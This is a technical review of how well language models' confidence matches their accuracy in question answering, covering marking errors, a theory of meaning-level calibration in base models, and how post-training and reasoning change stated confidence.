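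Several models did worse than this baseline despite reasonable accuracy, which is possible because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that always stated 100% and was right 63% of the time would score 0.37, about twice the baseline, although its answers would be far more accurate than guesses. The best score is harder to interpret because a low Brier score can come from high accuracy as well as good calibration, and the most accurate model in the test was not the best calibrated.

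*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) lists three further difficulties with open-ended questions: the possible answers are unlimited, their correctness depends on meaning rather than wording, and many commercial services hide the probabilities. The framework samples answers repeatedly and uses the frequency of each meaning as the measure of confidence. This is similar to the measure on which Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated.

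Experiments by Xia and colleagues and by Kim and Kang showed that the calibration of post-trained models on short factual answers depends heavily on the subject and the prompt, so an average across subjects and prompts would not describe any of them well.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The many working programs that large models wrote for Kadavath and colleagues show that a model can vary its answers even when it knows how to answer correctly. The same paper mentions a simpler example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. There are 74, so a model that knows them all and picks one at random gives each a probability of 0.0135, yet it is always right. A model that doesn't know what "composite" means and picks any number from 1 to 100 would spread its answers almost as widely but be right only 74% of the time.

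Ordinary questions can also be ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to dyslexia or an anagram. The question comes from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real searches in which more than half of the questions are ambiguous. Even in TriviaQA, a language model labeled about 16% of the questions as ambiguous.

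When a question has more than one acceptable answer, whether a model looks calibrated depends on the answer key. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "anagram" and "dyslexia". If the key lists both, the model is always right and looks badly underconfident. If the key lists only "anagram", the model is right half the time and looks perfectly calibrated. In the second case, the probability is a good estimate of whether the answer will match the key, but a poor estimate of whether it is acceptable.

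Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty measures on post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. High uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. For example, both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", depending on what counts as a level. A predictor that used only semantic entropy put the chance of an error on this question at 73.8%, although the model's answer was acceptable.

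They then trained a second predictor to estimate whether a question was ambiguous and used its output to adjust the first. They measured how well the score picked out wrong answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.641 alone and 0.761 with the adjustment. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results. Detecting ambiguity is also difficult, and the predictor's AUROC was only about 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on AmbigQA.

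*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that all the uncertainty measures rise when a question has several valid answers, because the probability is split among them and the samples differ. A wide spread of answers is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. When a question leaves out something essential, the model often picks one interpretation and answers it confidently. Its uncertainty is then lower than for questions it gets wrong, so users can't tell from the score that the question could mean something else.

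### Errors in marking

Calibration compares confidence with correctness, so a mistake in marking an answer affects the result just as a mistake in the confidence does. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to mark, apart from errors in the answer key. Jiang and colleagues left free-form answers out of their study because they had no reliable way to recognize a correct paraphrase.

Later researchers have mostly used software to mark answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 91% relied on automatic marking. The most common marker was another language model (26 papers), followed by exact or approximate text matching (14 papers). Only 23% of the papers with automatic marking checked it against human judgment.

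A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how its answers are marked. In an experiment in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a method that counts shared words marked 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions as correct and left 36.5% undecided. A small language model marked 54.6% of the same answers as correct. If the average confidence had been 0.60, the model that gave the answers would have looked overconfident by 34 points with the first method and by 5 with the second. The AUROC of the paper's uncertainty score changed much less, from 0.571 to 0.599.

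Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar difference. On AmbigQA, a language model judged 52.6% of Qwen3-14B's answers correct, while AlignScore, a stricter program that checks factual agreement, gave them an average score of 0.332. For example, AlignScore marked down "2001" where the key had "2001 fiscal year". On TriviaQA, where the answers are usually simple names, the two methods gave similar scores of 0.719 and 0.706.

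Even a marker with no bias towards strictness or leniency distorts the results. Suppose it rejects a fraction $f$ of the right answers and accepts the same fraction of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f = a + f(1-2a)$$

If the marker misgrades a fraction $f = 0.1$ of both right and wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated model's answers at 0.9 confidence are marked right 82% of the time, and those at 0.2 are marked right 26% of the time. The model seems overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom, although the marking errors cause both gaps. Most confidence scores are high, so the model usually appears overconfident. Marking errors at this rate could explain a gap of several points, but not the largest gaps in the literature.

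How answers are marked can also affect which uncertainty method appears best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that ROUGE and BLEU, two families of word-matching measures, disagreed substantially with each other and with language-model markers. Switching markers could change how often a given method ranked among the top three.

Müller and colleagues checked their marking by having three language models judge 10,000 responses to MMLU questions. All three agreed in 97.74% of cases, so the result hardly depends on which of them does the marking, though they could share mistakes. The responses were also judgments about a given option, which are much easier to mark than open answers.

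### What "poorly calibrated" can mean

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and the hedging in a model's prose are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. On the long-form benchmark, for example, answer frequencies followed accuracy but P(True) scores did not, even though both were measured on the same models and responses. A claim that one of these models is poorly calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the score.

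The phrase also covers faults with very different consequences. UnifiedQA's confidence on MMLU was too high by about 0.44 on average, which is a fault in the overall level of its confidence. In the long-form benchmark, the stated confidences of instruction-tuned models had no meaningful relationship to accuracy, so lowering them all would not have helped anyone decide which answers to trust.

A justified claim about calibration specifies the model and its training, the confidence score, the question format, the questions and how the answers were marked. The evidence supports the claims that instruction-tuned models state confidences that are too high on difficult scientific questions, and that most of them put too much probability on a single answer letter. It doesn't support the general claim that language models are poorly calibrated on question answering, because large base models are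 a well-documented exception when they choose among visible, lettered options.

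## When calibration extends from wording to meaning

A lettered option is both a single token and a complete answer, so a model that is calibrated on tokens is also calibrated on answers. An answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, but log loss depends on the probability of one exact string, and probability given to a different sentence with the same meaning does not reduce it. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were still usually calibrated on meaning when they answered directly, so that the share of a model's answers that meant "Paris" matched the chance that Paris was right. It is not obvious why training on exact strings would produce this match.

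Their paper, which appeared in November 2025 and then at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), offers an explanation for the result and for the cases where calibration fails. If a model's meaning-level confidence is wrong, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its log loss. Training should find that adjustment, but only if the model can predict what it is about to answer.

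### Grouping responses by meaning

The theory starts with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a response $z$ and returns the group the response belongs to. A group's probability is the total probability of the strings in it, as in semantic entropy. The model's confidence on a question is the probability of the largest group, written $v$. Meaning-level confidence estimates $v$ from a limited number of samples. The model is calibrated if, among all the questions with $v = 0.7$, the reference answer falls in the largest group 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this definition matches an earlier one from *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*.

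The function could group responses by language or first letter instead of meaning, and the theorems would still apply. A lettered multiple-choice question is the special case where each letter is its own group. A model can be calibrated for one grouping but not another, and the theory is meant to explain which groupings it is calibrated for.

### An adjustment that would lower the loss

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. The table shows one of these questions, "What is the capital of France?", with invented probabilities.

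| Response | Group | Probability | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| It's Paris | Paris | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Rome | Rome | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| It's Berlin | Berlin | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same number, here 0.643, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The largest group's total probability falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the ratio between the probabilities of the two ways of writing "Paris" stays the same.

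On this question the adjustment makes the model worse, because Paris is right. But it applies to every question with a confidence of 0.7, and the largest group is wrong on 40% of those. The average improvement is 0.023 nats per answer, the same as in the earlier example, where the model predicted 0.7 for a token that follows 60% of the time. The adjustment does not require knowing which answers are wrong.

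In general, the multiplier can be $e^{\tau(v)}$ for any function $\tau$ that depends only on the confidence. A model is locally loss-optimal for this family of adjustments if none of them would lower its average log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its largest groups if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

The proof rests on a short calculation. For questions with confidence $v$ and accuracy $a$, multiplying the largest group by $e^t$ changes the average loss by

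$$\log\bigl(1 - v + v e^{t}\bigr) - a\,t$$

At $t = 0$ the slope of this expression is $v - a$, so a small step in one direction lowers the loss whenever confidence differs from accuracy. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no step of any size lowers the loss.

A second result covers models that are only approximately calibrated. For log loss, the square of the calibration error is at most half the amount by which the best adjustment could reduce the loss. If no adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.02 nats per answer, confidence differs from accuracy by at most 0.1 on average. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, which introduced local loss optimality, gives the bound for yes-or-no predictions, and this result extends it to many possible answers.

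### Why the model has to foresee its own answer

The equivalence doesn't by itself show that any real model is calibrated. For that, training has to find the helpful adjustments, and a language model can only make them one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what this involves. The adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ is proportional to

$$P(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \Bigl[\,1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(v)} - 1\bigr)\, g_i\,\Bigr]$$

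where $g_i$ is the chance that the response will end up in the largest group, given everything written up to and including $z_i$.

In the example, a response that starts with "Paris" is certain to be in the largest group, so $g$ is 1 and the bracket is 0.643. For "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the bracket is 1. A response that starts with "It's" has a 70% chance of continuing with "Paris", the same as the chance before any token was written. Its bracket is 0.75, and the probability of "It's" stays at 0.30 after rescaling. The correction comes one token later, when the probability of "Paris" after "It's" drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

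To make these corrections, the network needs its confidence $v$ before it writes anything, because $v$ determines the size of the adjustment. Then, for each possible next token, it needs the chance that the response will end in the largest group. Neither requires the network to be able to answer correctly. A model could be wrong about a country's capital and still predict accurately that it will name a certain city in 70% of its responses.

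This is easy for a short factual question, since the answer is only a few tokens away. It is much harder for a math problem that the model solves in writing. The confidence $v$ is then the share of the model's possible chains of reasoning that end in the most common answer. To compute that share at the start, the network would have to solve the problem before writing the steps it uses to solve it. An adjustment that lowers the loss may well exist, but training is unlikely to find it.

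### Which steps have a proof

The full argument is a chain of three steps, and only the last one has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict which group its answer will fall in, the adjustments are easy to learn. | A proof that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from these predictions |
| If an adjustment is easy to learn and would lower the loss, pretraining has already made it. | An assumption, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
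| If no such adjustment would lower the loss, the model is calibrated. | A complete proof, which also works in reverse |

The circuit shows that a slightly larger network could represent the adjusted model, but not that training would produce it. The related result in the second row comes from a 2024 paper by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments would not improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Training may not reach that best network in practice.

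The second step is the most open to doubt because it assumes that training makes even very small reductions in loss. In the example, correcting a ten-point error saves 0.023 nats in total across the tokens of the answer. There is some direct evidence that training achieves such small reductions for single tokens. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the predictions of base models, the log loss barely fell. But they did not group responses by meaning, so their test doesn't settle whether the assumption holds for meanings.

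The argument also requires the model to be loss-optimal on the test questions, not just on its training text as a whole. Otherwise, overconfidence on trivia could cancel out underconfidence on arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch a version of the theorem for several question sets at once, which also requires that the model can tell which set a question comes from. They think this is easy for the sets they used. It should be easier still in their experiments, because every prompt contained five solved examples from the same set.

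The theory covers only the confidence in the largest group. Calibrating the probabilities of all the groups together would require adjustments that depend on the whole distribution, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider the family of such adjustments too large for a model to learn.

They also use the theory to explain why language models differ from image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about how many images the network labels correctly and often continue training while the held-out loss gets worse. There is no reason to expect a network trained this way to be loss-optimal.

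### The test on base models

The theory predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no prediction about models trained with other objectives or models that reason before answering. A badly calibrated base model that answers short questions directly would therefore be evidence against the theory, but a well-calibrated chat model would not.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, GSM8K (math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math problems), and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's 2024 models).

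Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought (written reasoning followed by an answer). Only the math prompts used chain of thought. Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. For the factual questions, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reduced each response to a short answer and judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Most of the math answers needed only text matching. The measure of calibration was a smoothed version of ECE.

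Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even though the sentence prompts used deliberately varied wording, which gave a model many ways to phrase each answer. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031 in these two styles.

Model size made no significant difference to calibration. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model gives more wrong answers, but its samples also disagree more, so its confidence is lower. On lettered questions, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. The theory doesn't explicitly depend on size, but size could have an indirect effect if a very small model can't predict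 its own answers.

These results don't show that the confidence ranks answers equally well in every model. A weak model could be well calibrated on hard questions just by having the same low confidence on all of them.

### Training on preferences

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Their calibration errors varied widely with the style of the response. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the errors for the post-trained versions of the same three Qwen3 models ranged from 0.099 to 0.951. An error of 0.951 is possible only if a model almost always gives the same answer to a given question and is almost always wrong. Trouble with the required format may partly explain an error that large, so the highest figures are not a good measure of overconfidence in general.

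A comparison of three related models gives a better idea of which kind of training harms calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of example responses. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the response in each pair that a rater preferred.

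The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated, as expected from the theory. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, so a model can lower its loss by correcting its confidence when it is wrong. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This objective is not a proper scoring rule, so it gives the model no incentive to correct its confidence.

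This result comes from one family of models and one DPO recipe. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that DPO and two reinforcement learning methods (PPO and GRPO) made calibration worse and that supervised fine-tuning afterwards restored it. The restoration suggests that the kind of loss matters more than further training itself.

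Nakkiran and colleagues broadened their claim about post-training between the two versions of their paper. In the 2025 abstract they blamed "RL instruction-tuning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), but in the ICLR abstract they wrote that "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration". The earlier wording fits the Mistral comparison better, since supervised fine-tuning is also instruction tuning and did much less harm. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* likewise calls post-training as a whole the root cause of miscalibration. Comparing base models with finished assistants can't show whether supervised fine-tuning contributes to the miscalibration, because it doesn't separate the stages of training.

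### Chain of thought on math problems

Base models became poorly calibrated on math when they reasoned before answering. The Qwen3 base models that had calibration errors of at most 0.031 with direct answers had errors of 0.202 to 0.230 on the same questions with a chain of thought.

Surprisingly, the base models were underconfident. Suppose a model solves a problem 50 times, and 30 of its solutions end in 102, the right answer, while the other 20 end in many different numbers. Its confidence in 102, the most common answer, is 30/50, or 0.6. If the most common answer is right on nearly every problem like this, accuracy is close to 1 and confidence is too low by about 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the solutions.

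A confidence of 0.6 is accurate for a single response chosen at random, which will be right 60% of the time, but too low for the most common of the 50 answers, which will nearly always be right.

The theory explains why training leaves this underconfidence in place. The model could lower its loss by giving more probability to chains of reasoning that end in 102. But to do that from the first token, it would have to recognize those chains before working out that 102 was the most common result.

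Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory does not predict the direction in either case. The difference may arise because the most common answer is more often wrong on hard problems, so the same level of agreement overstates the chance that that answer is correct.

### A probe of the model's own predictions

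The theory depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested directly. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the GSM8K problems. For each model and each style of response, they collected 50 responses per question and kept only the short final answers. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, to produce these answers straight from the question. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapted model had to skip the reasoning and predict the answer it would have led to.

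The adapter was trained to predict the model's own distribution of answers, including the wrong ones. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and its prediction on 2,000 held-out questions. If a model answers 72 in 60% of its samples and 27 in the other 40%, an adapter that gives each number a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.020 nats.

The original model was well calibrated where the divergence was low. The divergence was high in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration errors were also high in these cases.

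The correlation rests on only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family and one set of questions. Much of it comes from the contrast between direct answers and chains of thought, and other differences between those styles could also produce it. The smallest model's sentence answers are better evidence because they involved no written reasoning, yet the adapter predicted them poorly and the model was poorly calibrated, as the theory would suggest. But this is a single case. A stronger test would be to make a model better at predicting its own answers and check whether its calibration improves.

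The probe compares a model only with itself, so it needs no answer key. If the correlation holds elsewhere, developers could use the probe to estimate whether a base model will be calibrated on a new kind of question. They would still have to assume that the questions resemble the training text.

### Later tests with reasoning models

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* is an explicit follow-up to this work. Answer frequency tracked accuracy well even in long responses, so Müller and colleagues concluded that calibration at the level of meaning persists in multi-step reasoning. This seems to contradict the finding about chain of thought.

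Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. To compare methods, Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If bins at 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 have accuracies of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, the correlation is 1, although confidence is too low by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models could therefore occur alongside a very high correlation. But the measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because Müller and colleagues also plotted calibration curves, which they describe as well aligned.

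Unlike the earlier experiment, the follow-up had no base models in this part, and it drew 10 samples per prompt instead of 50. Many of its questions also asked only for a yes-or-no judgment, which leaves much less room for a weak plurality than a free numerical answer does. The theory allows for calibration after a chain of thought, so the follow-up doesn't refute it. But the follow-up does show that the claim in both abstracts that "chain-of-thought reasoning breaks calibration" is too general.

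*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* reports much worse calibration for recent commercial models, all post-trained. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large. The questions came from SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields. ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.69. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 but an accuracy of 0.482, so it often repeated the same wrong answer across samples.

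Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA, so the difference is consistent with damage from post-training. The comparison is not controlled, because the models are different and the researchers had no base versions of the commercial ones to test.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning meant to repair the damage. The method rewards each sampled response based on both its correctness and its agreement with the other samples. This changes how often the model gives each answer, whereas most earlier methods train a model to state its confidence.

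### Where the result applies

The share of the largest group slightly overestimates the model's true confidence, because the largest group is often one that chance made larger in the sample. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 0.5, but the larger group will average about 62% of 10 samples and 56% of 50. The researchers who tested the five commercial models avoided this problem by choosing the most common answer from half of the samples and measuring its frequency in the other half. This lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but never by more than 0.02. The overestimate therefore explains very little of those models' overconfidence. It is also too small to overturn the finding that base models are well calibrated.

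The finding applies to meaning-level confidence measured on samples drawn at temperature 1. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.69 and 0.31, so a calibrated model would look overconfident by nine points. Programs often use a lower temperature to get more reliable text, and confidence estimated from those samples would be too high.

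In every experiment, the prompt contained five examples from the same question set. These examples showed the model the format and the kind of question to expect, so the results don't establish how well a base model is calibrated when the prompt contains no examples.

The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text and have answers that the text usually gets right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated on a lettered version of TruthfulQA, so the failure may depend on the format. Open questions don't come with a list of options to show the model that a popular belief is one of several candidates.

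Meaning-level confidence is also too low when a question has several right answers, because the probability is split among them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proposes adding up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of using only the most common one.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With 50 responses to each of 10,000 questions, a single combination of model, question set and style requires 500,000 responses. Nakkiran and colleagues did not try to make the method efficient. An application that draws 10 samples per question instead of 50 would need a fifth of the compute, but its confidence could take only ten different values and would be more inflated on questions where the top answers are nearly tied.

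## How post-training changes a model's confidence

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks each response against a known answer or runs the code the model wrote.

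### Why rewards favor certainty

Suppose a model can narrow a certain kind of question down to two answers, A and B. A is right on 70% of these questions, but the model has no way to tell which ones. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

| Probability of A | Average reward | Average log loss |
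|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.389 |
| 1 | 0.700 | infinite |

When A is the right answer to 70% of the questions and the model gives A the same probability on each, the average reward rises with that probability until the model always answers A. Log loss is lowest at 0.7, the calibrated value, and is infinite at 1 because the model then gives the right answer zero probability on the other 30%. Log loss depends on the probability the model gave the right answer, while the reward depends only on the answer it produced. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets the same reward as one with a probability of 0.51.

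Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $q_0$ stands for the original probabilities, training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best probabilities are then

$$q(a) \propto q_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $r(a)$ is the average reward for answer $a$. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.7, the new optimum is 0.78 for $\beta=1$, 0.95 for $\beta=0.2$ and 0.99 for $\beta=0.1$. A stronger penalty keeps the probability closer to 0.7, but no finite value of $\beta$ leaves it there.

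Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that without a term to keep probability spread out, the best solution puts all of it on one correct response. This claim is too strong, because any division of the probability among correct responses earns the same reward. If every response is correct, high confidence is also justified. They attribute overconfidence to near-certainty that the model learns on the training questions and carries over to similar questions where the same response is wrong. The example with A and B shows that overconfidence can also arise on the training questions if the model cannot distinguish the cases.

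*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are right. Training on such rewards would teach a model to sound confident as well as to favor its best guess.

### GPT-4 and a temperature of 2.5

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4's letter probabilities with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The model was "highly calibrated" before post-training and significantly less so afterward. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. The report attributes the change to post-training as a whole, although later papers often cite it as an effect of reinforcement learning.

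In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment on RLHF models made from their own base models. The probabilities these models gave to the answer letters looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had preserved much of the base models' information about which answers were likely to be right.

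The two-answer example shows how one temperature could be enough. Suppose the original model is calibrated and $\beta$ is 1/3.

| Original probability of the likelier answer | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Reward training widens the gap between the two logits most where it was already largest. The effect is close to multiplying every gap by 2.5, so a temperature of 2.5 nearly reverses it. The example rewards correct answers rather than human preferences, and its value of $\beta$ is the one that makes a temperature of 2.5 fit, so it is only a possible explanation of what Kadavath and colleagues saw. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

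### Later comparisons of base and chat models

Chat models usually receive prompts in a format that labels each message as the user's or the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this format, rather than post-training, causes the poor calibration. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, with and without the chat format.

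| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Error rate, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

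Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format added another 0.027 to ECE and 1.1 percentage points to accuracy. For the Gemma models, ECE in the chat format is almost the same as the error rate, a sign of the polarization that Müller and colleagues described. The Llama models kept more of their original spread of confidence.

The paper says it computed ECE from all four options, but some of the values are too high for that. A model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the chosen answer alone. The reported values probably cover only the chosen answer.

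The same researchers also showed the models each option separately and asked how likely it was to be correct. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.021 in the base model to 0.655 in the chat version. Written percentages were poorly calibrated even before post-training, with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52 in the base models, and worse afterwards, at 0.41 to 0.71 in the chat format.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same pattern in three other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models. Confidence rose and calibration got worse, while accuracy changed little. The tuned models also gave less varied reasons when repeatedly asked to justify an answer, which is consistent with a general narrowing of their output distributions. Neither paper separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, whereas Nakkiran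 and colleagues did, and traced Mistral-7B's loss of calibration to training on preferences.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on math problems with known answers. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over five sets of math problems.

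| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (token-score test) | 0.490 | 0.604 |
| ECE, token confidence | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error, token confidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| ECE, verbalized confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error, verbalized confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC, verbalized confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

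Calibration improved as measured by ECE, which fell for token confidence on all five sets. The researchers point out that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so they also report positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token confidence, this error rose on all five sets. It is also larger than ECE after training, which is impossible under their formula as written. They presumably averaged over only the overconfident bins, in which case the rise means that the model's overconfidence was worse where it occurred.

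The positive calibration error of verbalized confidence fell after training. The clearest harm was to discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC after training was 0.532, barely better than chance.

The paper also shows average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition problems rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This can't be the same token score as in the ECE results, because with an accuracy of 27.5%, an average confidence of 0.88 would put ECE at 0.605 or more, and the paper reports 0.461. The direction of the change is credible, but its size is uncertain.

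Ma, Wen and colleagues prove that, in an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right, training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Making right responses more likely also raises the average confidence, which is already too high. But the calculation leaves out the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. That may be why ECE fell in the experiment. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward" and needs its own training.

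### When reasoning improves stated confidence

Reinforcement learning has also produced reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning and often state their confidence more accurately than chat models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning and chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The test sets included NonambigQA, which consists of factual questions with a single clear answer.

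| Chat model and reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718, 0.727 | 0.129, 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 0.517, 0.491 | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.814, 0.824 | 0.084, 0.029 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 0.640, 0.570 | 0.246, 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 0.715, 0.687 | 0.130, 0.104 |
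| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 0.511, 0.452 | 0.302, 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than the chat models but had lower ECE, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Across six reasoning models and six sets of questions, Yoon and colleagues report better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off because their tables list identical figures for two of the reasoning models, which is probably an error.

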